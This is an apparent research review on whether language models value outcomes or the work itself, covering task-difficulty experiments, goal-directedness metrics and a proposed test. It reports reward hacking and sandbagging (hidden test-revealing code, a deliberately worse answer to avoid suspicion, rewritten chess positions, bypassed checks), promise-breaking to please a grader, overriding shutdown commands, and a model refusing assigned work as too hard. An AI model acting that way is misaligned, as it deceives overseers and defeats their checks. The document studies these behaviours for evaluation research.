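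Mythos Preview doesn't always choose the task it judges most useful. In one case, its written reasoning described a cheap device for filtering water as more useful than an art installation about how a non-human animal senses the world, but the model chose to develop the installation.

This is weak evidence that the model's choices depend on what a task involves. Mythos Preview probably rated harmful tasks low under every wording, which would raise all the correlations. The shared queue also existed only in the prompt, and the model may not have treated it as real. Finally, a model could be seeking a result other than usefulness. One seeking to produce an impressive answer might also prefer the art installation, no matter who was going to build the filter.

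Later models' preferences look more directly concerned with process. Mythos 5.1 slightly prefers tasks that let it decide how to do the work, even when the finished product is the same. Chu and Schulz similarly suggest that children at play enjoy choosing how much effort to make. Opus 5 likes tasks with tight constraints, such as writing a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself. Suits would recognise the appeal of such obstacles, but they came with the request, whereas the children in Chu and Schulz's study added their own by keeping to the spiral.

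### Choosing which potion to brew

An experimenter can learn more from a task that a model can clearly fail. Molinaro and colleagues gave five models a text version of the potion game that 175 people had played earlier. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, which its developers had trained on data from psychology experiments.

Each model played 50 times, choosing on every turn among potions that needed two or four ingredients. A surprise test at the end covered all six potions. The table gives averages.

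| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a two-ingredient potion | 61% | 62% | 93% | 62% | 88% | 63% |
| Picked the same potion as last turn | 54% | 53% | 93% | 93% | 94% | 35% |
| Right recipe while learning | 40% | 70% | 87% | 7% | 68% | 26% |
| Right recipe in the test | 64% | 99% | 22% | 16% | 19% | 17% |

Molinaro and colleagues conclude that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 favoured the easier, two-ingredient potions more than people did, but this is doubtful for Claude. Claude's average rate of choosing easy potions was almost the same as people's, although its median was higher, at 100 per cent compared with 63. In all 50 games, the potion Claude picked most often was the first on the list. It therefore picked an easy potion nearly every time when the list began with one, and hardly ever when it didn't.

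The comparison with people also needs a baseline. In the example game that Molinaro and colleagues print, four of the six potions need two ingredients, so a player choosing at random would pick a two-ingredient potion 67 per cent of the time. People, Gemini and Centaur all chose these potions slightly less often than that.

The number of ingredients isn't a very good measure of difficulty. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion has 24, so a first guess fails about 92 per cent of the time with two ingredients and 96 per cent with four. Once a model has found a recipe, it can read the answer in its earlier turns. The easiest choice is then any potion it already knows how to make, whether that takes two ingredients or four.

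GPT-5 almost always made that choice. In its median game, it gave the right recipe on nearly every turn while learning, then scored 17 per cent in the test, about what a player who knew one recipe in six would score. Qwen3 did much the same. Both models behaved like outcome-seeking agents trying to fill the flask, although nobody had offered them a reward for filling it. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

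Habit is another possible explanation. Claude also repeated its potion 93 per cent of the time, but it got the recipe right on only 7 per cent of turns. Molinaro and colleagues later had GPT-5.4 play the game in a web browser, as people had. It repeated its potion 84 per cent of the time but got the recipe right on only 27 per cent of turns. GPT-5 did favour recipes that had worked, so habit alone doesn't explain its choices, though habit may have strengthened them.

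Gemini, by contrast, learned almost every recipe and changed potions about as often as people did. When Molinaro and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before answering, it repeated its last potion on only 30 per cent of turns and rotated through all six. It might have valued learning, or it might have expected a test, since psychology experiments often end with one.

No version of the potion game varied what a player gained by succeeding, so we can't tell whether a prize for each correct potion would have made Gemini choose recipes it already knew more often.

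### Promising a model money

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues did vary the reward in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested five older models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct.

Researchers first asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated it was to do each of about 1,300 tasks. In separate sessions, they offered it 1,500 random pairs of tasks and told it to choose one task from each pair and carry it out. The models tended to choose the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it was offered a pair, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the other. When it chose differently the second time, the two ratings didn't differ significantly.

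What a model writes about its motivation predicts what it chooses, but only loosely. For the model in which this link was weakest, a gap of 50 points would predict the choice correctly only about seven times in ten. Nahum and colleagues stopped each session once the model had chosen, so the models never did the tasks they picked.

They then added a sentence to one task in each pair. The sentence promised $1,000 for completing the task, threatened punishment, or described the task as futile. The models chose a task more often when it offered money or carried a threat, and strongly avoided it when it was described as futile.

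These choices suggest that the models respond to consequences, or at least to descriptions of them. They don't show a difficulty shift, because the money came with taking a random task rather than with succeeding at a task of any difficulty. Measuring that shift would require a flat prize, such as the same $1,000 for succeeding at either an easy or a hard version of one task.

The sentence about futility made two claims, that the task was probably too hard for the model and that the model's effort would make no real difference. A model that avoided the task could have been responding to either claim.

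The models' explanations of their ratings have the same problem. Low ratings often came with words like "tedious" and "repetitive". One model gave a low rating to counting from one to a billion because it was repetitive and would take so long, which are reasons that concern the task's length. Models used both "challenge" and "straightforward" when explaining high ratings.

### Giving up on somebody else's task

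The experiments above let the model choose between tasks. An experiment from August 2026 instead assigned the difficulty and tested whether the model gave up. The model was Qwen-3-Coder-30B, which writes code and doesn't reason in words before acting.

The experimenters asked the model to add a small file to a software package and to install a check that would block any changes while the code contained type errors. A type error is a mistake such as using text where the program requires a number. They also told the model to fix any errors that came up. The package contained 10, 51 or 258 type errors, depending on the version, and the model attempted each version 100 times.

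| Type errors | Quit without saving its changes | Quit without trying to fix anything | Got round the check | Fixed the errors and saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 25 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 33 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 22 | 0 |

The few remaining runs ended in neither way. As the number of errors rose, the share of quitting runs in which the model made no repairs went from 2 per cent to 78 and then 93 per cent. Cheating, such as saving the changes with the check switched off, didn't clearly increase, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 19 percentage points. In some runs the model counted the blocked change as a success, because the block proved that the check worked.

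The experimenters then varied the credit they promised for the version with 258 errors, though they never gave any. When they told the model that only a complete solution would earn credit, in 1 run out of 100 it started a repair that the type checker confirmed. When they promised credit in proportion to the number of errors fixed, it did so in 41.

This is roughly how an outcome-seeking agent should behave. Most of the errors took about one line to fix, so fixing 258 of them was more long than difficult. But under all-or-nothing credit, a longer job is harder to get credit for, because every repair must be correct. If the model fixes each error correctly 99 per cent of the time, it would complete all 10 repairs 90 per cent of the time, all 51 about 60 per cent, and all 258 only about 7 per cent. With proportional credit, it should expect 99 per cent of the marks however many errors there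 are.

But the model may not have considered how likely it was to succeed. It saw the full list of errors but didn't estimate how long they would take to fix. It may also have read the promise of partial credit as a hint that the experimenters wanted the repairs. It mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 runs with partial credit, so we can't tell from what it wrote why it worked harder.

The measure of success was also imperfect. One run ended with a single reported error out of 258 and a score of 0.996, but that error was a syntax error. Type checkers usually stop at syntax errors, so it may have hidden others, and the model wrote in its closing message that some type errors remained.

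The experiment changed the reward but kept the number of errors at 258, so it measured how willing the model was to start. The model couldn't ask for a package with fewer errors, so again we can't see whether it would have chosen a different difficulty.

### Why quitting isn't the same as choosing an easier task

An agent that abandons a hard task may still like a challenge. In the ring-toss model, suppose one child loves throwing and has no prize to win (*A* = 1, *V* = 0), while another only wants a sticker (*A* = 0, *V* = 1). Both mind the effort equally (*k* = 1), and stopping is worth 0 to each.

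| | Made to stand where 95% of throws miss | Free to stand anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loves throwing | Worth −0.76, so she quits | Stands at 0.375 |
| Wants the sticker | Worth −0.90, so she quits | Stands at 0 |

Both children will leave if an adult makes them throw from the far line, so their motives become visible only when they can choose where to stand. Kidd's four-year-olds, for example, soon gave up at the farthest line but kept throwing when they could pick their distance.

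Persisting with a hard task is equally ambiguous, since the agent may have no easier way to get the result, like Hurka's farmer.

Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for tasks with high difficulty scores of any model in Anthropic's test at the time. Yet several people using it inside the company reported that it sometimes gave up on assigned work, claimed the work was too difficult, and still refused to continue after several more messages. Anthropic suspects these were not isolated incidents.

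An agent can like hard tasks and still turn away from impossible ones, so Mythos Preview's behaviour may be consistent. But the two kinds of task may also have differed in how clearly they reveal failure. A model can invent an imaginary language without anyone pointing out a mistake, but code that doesn't run has plainly failed. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview seldom expressed frustration at work, and that when it did, it was nearly always failing at something. A model that prefers open-ended problems could therefore appear to like challenge until it has to face failure.

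### Is it just the order of the options?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the first potion listed. If Molinaro and colleagues hadn't recorded where each potion appeared, this habit would have looked like a preference about difficulty.

Shuffling the options keeps a habit of picking the first one from looking like a preference for hard or easy tasks. Suppose a model prefers the harder of two tasks 80 per cent of the time, but in three choices out of ten it ignores the tasks and picks whichever comes first. If each task comes first equally often, the model will pick the harder one 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71 per cent of the time, so the habit makes its preference look weaker. Nahum and colleagues randomised the order of each pair, so position is unlikely to explain their results.

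The order of the list seems to explain only part of Claude's behaviour. Molinaro and colleagues also had the models play a fishing game, in which players filled a net with one kind of sea animal and could switch when another kind became more plentiful. The order of the animals changed on every turn, but Claude still abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 games. In the potion game, the list order seems to have determined which goal Claude chose first, and a strong tendency to repeat its choices kept it on that goal.

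### How much does the wording matter?

A model can answer one question very consistently but give different answers when asked another way. Anthropic asked Claude models to choose between being slightly more helpful to a user and a change to their own circumstances, such as having a say in their training. It repeated each question 30 times, varying the phrasing and the order of the options. Mythos Preview's answers differed from its usual one only 8 per cent of the time.

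The context given with the question had a much larger effect. With a neutral question, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the change to its circumstances over a minor improvement in its helpfulness 47 per cent of the time. This rose to 80 per cent when the model was told that the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, and to 90 per cent with an added note that training might lead models to undervalue their own welfare.

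The models ranked in the same order under every version, though. If the same is true of task preferences, concluding that Mythos 5 leans further towards hard tasks than Opus 4.8 is safer than concluding that either model likes hard tasks in absolute terms.

Models also vary in how consistent their ratings are. When Nahum and colleagues asked for the same motivation rating twice, most models' answers changed by about 5 points on average, but Llama 3.1's changed by about 16. A small difference between Llama's ratings of two tasks could easily disappear if it rated them again.

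### Are the models imitating people?

The best evidence for imitation comes from what models write about their motivation. Nahum and colleagues asked 162 people to judge how motivated either a typical person or a typical AI system would be to do 60 tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the judgements about people and at 0.39 with those about AI systems.

One of the tasks was volunteering at an animal shelter. People expected other people to be motivated to do it and AI systems not to be, but the models reported high motivation. A language model can't walk a dog, so the answer most likely comes from the many people who have written about how much they enjoy this kind of volunteering. The promise of $1,000 may have worked in a similar way. A model in an experiment can't spend the money, but if it was trained on enough text about people working for money, it can continue that pattern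 without wanting any.

Imitation explains the models' choices of difficulty less well. Molinaro and colleagues told some models to act as university students taking part in a psychology study for course credit. GPT-5 still picked two-ingredient potions 92 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent without the instruction. Centaur, a model trained specifically to predict people's choices, matched people's average preference for two-ingredient potions but behaved quite unlike them on most other measures.

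Differences between Claude models are another reason to doubt that language models simply reproduce what people write about challenges. Anthropic describes the text the Claude models learned from in nearly the same terms for each model, so imitation should have given them similar preferences. But Mythos 5 prefers the hardest versions of a task to the easiest, while Opus 4.8 prefers the reverse. Something later in training, or a difference in ability, probably made them diverge.

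### Character that comes from training

After a Claude model has learned from text, Anthropic trains it to behave in line with Claude's constitution, a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have. A model that has learned to act as a curious and engaged assistant might choose the more interesting of two tasks because such an assistant would. Anthropic doesn't say that it trains for a preference about difficulty, so any such preference may be a side effect.

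Models that learn a similar character should share tastes, and some of the patterns fit this explanation. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 rank tasks similarly, with an agreement of 0.88, and both like inventing things even more when a task involves more invention. But Anthropic can't yet say what causes the remaining differences between models. It suggests that its welfare tests, which include the task preferences, may reflect a mixture of character, tone, welfare and whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

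A preference can be real even if training produced it, just as people's love of climbing can be real even if it came partly from climbers they grew up admiring. It is more useful to ask how far the preference extends. If Mythos 5 prefers hard tasks only when a prompt invites it to express its tastes, the preference is just part of how it answers such questions, and we shouldn't expect it to affect the model's work. If it also picks the harder of two jobs when nobody has asked what it likes, and when the easier job would earn the same credit more reliably, the preference affects what it does.

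## What could such a test show about an AI system's goals?

Letting an AI system choose the difficulty of its task could help show whether it values the result or the activity. Existing measures of goal-directedness, meaning how strongly a system pursues a goal, don't separate the two. The difference could matter because a system that wants only the result has a reason to take shortcuts, and one that values the activity has a reason to continue when it should stop.

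### How researchers measure goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, count a system as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a goal helps to predict its behaviour. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. An observer who assumes nothing about the mouse gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The score is how much better the observer predicts by assuming that the mouse wants the cheese:

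score = average log(probability given to the actual move) − log(1/2).

If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. If it goes there 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction allows for mistakes and the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

Suppose a child can stand at a near or a far line, and her assumed goal is to hit the peg. She scores 0.69 whether she always stands near or always stands far, because the measure counts consistently avoiding a goal as equally goal-directed as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues note that an analyst could make the score for always standing far negative instead, but then a child who loves hard throws would look like one who wants to miss.

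The analyst could also assume that her goal is to throw from the far line. That assumption predicts her choices perfectly, but it would do so even if she stood there out of habit. With a wide enough choice of goals, any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for pursuing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. They also prove that if an agent can affect a goal only through certain intermediate steps, it scores at least as high for those steps as for the goal, so a high score for an activity doesn't show that the agent values it for its own sake.

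Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses when somebody gives it a goal. In one task, the model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy, so it needs several to be reasonably sure which blocks are tallest. Everitt and colleagues test separately how well the model estimates the height of a single block, then simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. The score is

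(actual height − height from random choice) / (height at full ability − height from random choice).

If random choice gives 15 cm on average, full ability would give 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm, it scores 0.5.

Most of the eight models tested, which are now old, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model measured a block fewer times when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate the block's height. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but it still fell short of its full ability.

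A low score shows that a model held back, but a high score doesn't show what its goal was. A model whose goal is a tall tower and one whose goal is to measure blocks could both score 1. Everitt and colleagues also made a 15-block tower fall down and checked whether the model rebuilt it, but a model whose goal is to stack blocks would rebuild it as readily as one whose goal is the tower.

An experimenter could learn more by letting the model choose its ruler. If any correct tower earns the same reward, a model whose only goal is the tower should choose the most accurate ruler, while a model whose goal is to work out heights from poor measurements might choose a noisier one. Everitt and colleagues' separate tests of ability would still be useful, because they show how likely the model is to fail with each ruler.

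Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that a goal can always be made more specific. A tennis player might want to win, or to win within a certain number of minutes, and it is generally hard for an observer to tell which. By the same reasoning, the mountaineer also wants a result, which is to reach the summit on foot by a hard route. This is a fair point about labels, but the mountaineer would still refuse a helicopter ride to the summit. We can still test which details of a result an agent will give something up for.

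Guessing at those details is harder with a language model than with a mouse. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what drives most animals, but nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any. The paper suggests studying models that act as well as talk, since their actions can contradict what they write. Choosing a difficulty is such an action if the model then has to do the task.

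### Shortcuts and endless work

An outcome-seeking system has a reason to take the easiest route to its result, even one that nobody intended. There is good evidence that models take such routes, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. In an example from Anthropic, a model got unauthorised access to the right answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

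*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program. Someone who played for love of chess would have no reason to do that.

These models behaved as if they wanted the score or the win more than they wanted to solve the problem or play the game. But as Højmark and colleagues note, a model could learn to skip difficult tests every time out of habit, without any general wish for reward.

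A process-seeking system would cause different problems. It might stretch a job out, make the solution needlessly complicated or resist stopping. The evidence for this is much weaker. Summerfield and colleagues describe a report that models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, even when they were instructed not to. Process-seeking could explain that, but so could a goal of finishing all the problems, or confusion caused by conflicting instructions. Everitt and colleagues mostly found that models stopped too early. Some weaker models kept measuring the same block for a long time, but they seemed to be stuck in a loop.

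Needless complexity is also hard to interpret, because a model that adds unnecessary detail may be aiming at a better result. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that seven models wrote longer and more elaborate texts when told to try harder, and that other models judged those texts better. There doesn't yet seem to be a clear case of a language model prolonging its work because it values the work.

Knowing which kind of agent a model is could also affect what developers offer it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended motives may take few resources to satisfy, with a wish for reward as the leading candidate. Developers could grant the reward as long as they didn't notice the AI acting dangerously. This is close to a completion offer, so it should appeal to an outcome-seeker. A process-seeker might instead want more of the activity,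 which could take more resources to provide.

### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The closest existing test of what a model seeks comes from Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI. During reinforcement learning, a grader (usually an automatic process) scores the model's answers. A model that seeks to satisfy the grader and one that seeks to do what its developers intend will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, just as Smith and Jones do on the same roundabout road. We can tell them apart only when their aims conflict.

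Højmark and colleagues created that conflict by changing what the models believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, and trained two copies of a model on them. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers programs to build lists in one compact line and users who prefer a step-by-step loop. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference, so the copies couldn't simply imitate one. The measure is

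grader gap = rate of compact lists when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them.

The experiment needed two opposing preferences because the results would be ambiguous with only one. A model that learns only that the grader likes compact lists may assume that users like them too, and write them to be helpful.

They then tried a more serious conflict. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, even though it needed the tool to finish the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The models were versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training.

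| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. These results are strong evidence about one training run, though Højmark and colleagues caution that other runs could differ.

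The experiment shows which result a model favours, but not whether it favours results over activities, since pleasing the grader and pleasing the developer are both results. It also can't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it for a further purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. The method could still be useful in tests of difficulty choice, because it lets experimenters change what a model expects to gain without mentioning a prize in the prompt.

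### A proposed test

The test below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used on children, animals and AI systems. Nobody appears to have run the full test on a language model.

The model chooses one of five difficulty levels, then works out a five-digit code from ten clues that allow only one answer. Harder levels take more steps of reasoning, but the puzzle and its answer don't get longer. The experimenter should also record how much working the model writes at each level, since a model that chooses easy puzzles may be avoiding effort rather than failure.

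1. Before offering any choice, give the model 200 puzzles at each level and adjust them until it fails about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time. With 200 puzzles, the measured rates should be within about 7 percentage points of the true ones. Then tell the model its own failure rates.
2. Let it choose one of five themes for the puzzle, such as ships or birds, as a win-irrelevant setting. Shuffle both lists every time.
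3. Run separate sessions with no prize and with small, medium and large flat prizes.
4. In each session, announce a last round with nothing after it, and keep the prize the same as before.
5. In some last rounds, make a completion offer, in which the model gets the solved puzzle and the prize if it agrees not to attempt the puzzle.
6. Repeat everything in different words. Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions in their game with acrobatic moves, and in another version used invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets", to check that their results didn't depend on the story. Labels such as "challenge" should also change, because a model might respond to the word alone.

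### Three invented agents

Suppose three agents take the test and make no mistakes. Agent A cares only about the prize. Agent B also values solving puzzles, as the child in the ring-toss model values throwing, with *A* = 1 in the formula and no effort cost. Agent C cares only about results but expects a hard exam later, and thinks practising at level 0.7 instead of 0.1 is worth 3. All three agents value the prizes at 1, 2 and 4.

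| Situation | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prize | All levels equally often | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Prize worth 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Prize worth 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Prize worth 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Last round, prize worth 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Completion offer, prize worth 1 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |

With no prize, A and B both choose an average difficulty of 0.5, but only A's difficulty levels vary widely. If B's themes vary widely while its difficulty stays at 0.5, B probably cares about difficulty in particular.

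A's move to the easiest level for even the smallest prize supports outcome-seeking, although A had no earlier preference to give up.

B moves to easier levels in steps as the prize grows. When the prize is worth 1, B prefers level 0.3, which is worth 0.7 + 0.84 = 1.54 to it. That is more than the prize alone, so B also refuses the completion offer, which would give it the prize without playing. This pattern supports process-seeking, although pride could produce it too. When the prize is worth 4, playing is worth at most 3.96 to B, so it should accept the offer, even though it values puzzles just as much.

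Judging by the first four rows alone, C seems to love puzzles the most of the three. By choosing level 0.7 over level 0.1, it loses 0.6 of a prize, or 2.4 when the prize is worth 4, but gains practice worth 3. Once it believes there is no exam, it takes the easy puzzle and accepts the completion offer. If C doesn't believe the announcement, it will keep choosing hard puzzles and may also refuse the offer, so the test will wrongly suggest that it values the activity.

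A real model's choices would be noisier. Over 100 sessions, an agent that picked levels at random would usually average between about 0.44 and 0.56, so the experimenter could easily detect a shift of 0.2. Running more sessions wouldn't remove the effect of a misunderstanding present in all of them, such as a model's belief that hard puzzles earn extra credit.

### Trying it on models with known aims

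Before relying on such a test, researchers should check that it gives the right answer for models whose aims they already know. Højmark and colleagues did this by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they first instructed the model to act for that party and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that party were its own goal, and trained it on the results.

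On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified all three versions. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this version had learned its aim less well than the others. That is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but they needed this explanation only after the test had failed.

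Better evidence came from two models that Redwood Research had trained independently to cheat on programming tests. Before that training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one coding habit was 33 points for gpt-oss-120b and 2 points for Kimi K2.5. In the versions that cheated, the gaps were 86 and 15 points. Redwood already had the impression that the gpt-oss model had come to seek reward more strongly.

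For a test based on the difficulty a model chooses, researchers could reward one model only for correct answers and another for working through puzzles of medium difficulty, whether or not it solved them. They would have to train the models on tasks unlike those in the test, because otherwise a model that had learned to pick the middle level would pass by repeating its training. A model might also have learned something other than what they rewarded, so they would need to check its behaviour in other ways too. Højmark and colleagues warn that a small amount of training may produce surface patterns instead of deep preferences.

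The people judging the results shouldn't know which model is which. For example, they could be given nine models, three trained to resemble each of the agents in the table, and asked to sort them into three groups of three. Guessing would get all nine right only once in 1,680 attempts on average. The judges should also try models that hide their aims. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have released one for other researchers to test their methods on. It exploits flaws in how graders score answers and conceals that this is its objective.

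### Would a model see through it?

Models sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues print examples, chosen for effect, from experiments whose prompts stated the grader's preference. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another treated the stated preference as a trap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account of the work, concludes that such experiments can sometimes detect reward-seeking but "are bound to fail" as a reliable measurement.

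The puzzle test has the same problem. A model that suspects researchers are looking for curiosity might try to please them by choosing harder puzzles and refusing the completion offer. It would then behave just like Agent B while seeking an outcome, the researchers' approval.

One remedy is to hide the choice in ordinary work. *Stated values revealed habits*, an article about measuring models' attitudes to animals, recommends hiding "a needle in a haystack" instead of asking about toy dilemmas. An experimenter could give a model a long programming job in which one step allows two acceptable methods, one of which fails more often. If the model keeps choosing the riskier method when both would earn the same credit, it is less likely to be doing so to look curious. The experimenter would have to make sure the riskier method wasn't also shorter or more familiar.

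Another remedy is to change the model's beliefs through training. Researchers could train one copy to believe that the grader gives full marks for solving a puzzle at any level, and another to believe that the grader doesn't mark the puzzles at all. The difference between the levels they chose would be the difficulty shift. Neither copy would see a prize in its prompt. This may stop working if future models notice that somebody has altered their beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether they will.

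### Would a prize mean anything to it?

A promised prize may also have no value to a model. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* first measured the preferences of seven models by having them choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals. The researchers then told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant summary, report on a technical failure or translation won a competition.

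No model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred than for one it didn't. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. Telling the models to try harder did improve their writing, and harmful outcomes made it worse. One reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had changed their behaviour in the same kind of prompt. This makes the reader's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a model may avoid helping with something harmful even in a story.

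The competition measured how well models performed, not what they chose. In Nahum and colleagues' experiment, promises of money changed which tasks models picked, so a prize may affect a model's choices without making it try harder. Still, an observer could mistake a model's indifference to the prize for a strong love of hard puzzles. To guard against this, the experimenter should first offer two identical puzzles, only one with a prize. If the model chooses them equally often, the prize has no detectable effect, and the sessions with prizes can't show whether the model values the activity.

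A good mark from a grader is probably a better prize than money or pandas, at least for models like the late version of o3. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this model would break a promise to get a good mark.

### One model, several motives

A model may want only the answer in one setting and care about something else in another. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, not as a fixed trait. During training, for instance, o3's grader gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but the growth was uncertain on some longer ones. A model might prefer hard code puzzles and still look for the easiest way to fix a bug. The puzzle test should therefore be one of several, and at least some of the others should resemble the work the model will do.

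Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked roughly the same for goal-directedness across their tasks, which gives some hope that a result in one setting will carry over to others. But all their main tasks involved blocks, and they would like to see the measure tried on hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

### The risk of reading too much into behaviour

Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting him. Nim's longest sequence, of 16 signs, was mostly a repeated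 request for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in the research on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated conclusions. In one of their examples, a model is told to recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between the two, yet some researchers give a model equally contradictory instructions about shutting itself down and treat the same wavering as evidence of danger.

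The same criticism applies to tests of difficulty. A transcript in which a model picks the hardest puzzle and writes that it loves a challenge is comparable to the "water bird" anecdote. Researchers would need to know how often the model picks that puzzle, how often it would do so by chance, and whether the instructions hinted at it. As a simple control, they could have the model choose among five desserts, using the same layout and wording. If it also favours the dessert described as hardest to eat, it probably isn't responding to anything about puzzles.

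The paper had a mixed reception. In *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, Mayne agrees with its recommendations because tests that exaggerate one danger draw people and money away from others. He concedes that frightening demonstrations probably bring more of both into the field, but thinks they damage its credibility and make progress harder to measure. Other researchers reply that a single striking case can prove that something is possible. That defence is weaker for a test based on chosen difficulty, because choosing a hard option once proves very little about what an agent values.

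Some later work uses stricter designs. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of its scenarios separately, and it tests whether models scheme spontaneously separately from whether they can scheme with guidance. A test of difficulty needs the same separation, because a model may be able to solve hard puzzles without being inclined to.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether it makes sense to say that a model wants anything. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. Their critics answer that if a model plays a character with beliefs and desires, we can reasonably talk about that character's desires, and that the most important character is the assistant people usually meet. The critics' view seems good enough for a test of difficulty. If that assistant keeps choosing hard puzzles when easy ones would get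 the same mark, the preference will affect users whether it belongs to the model or the character. But researchers would have to repeat the test when the model plays a different character, because that character might choose differently.
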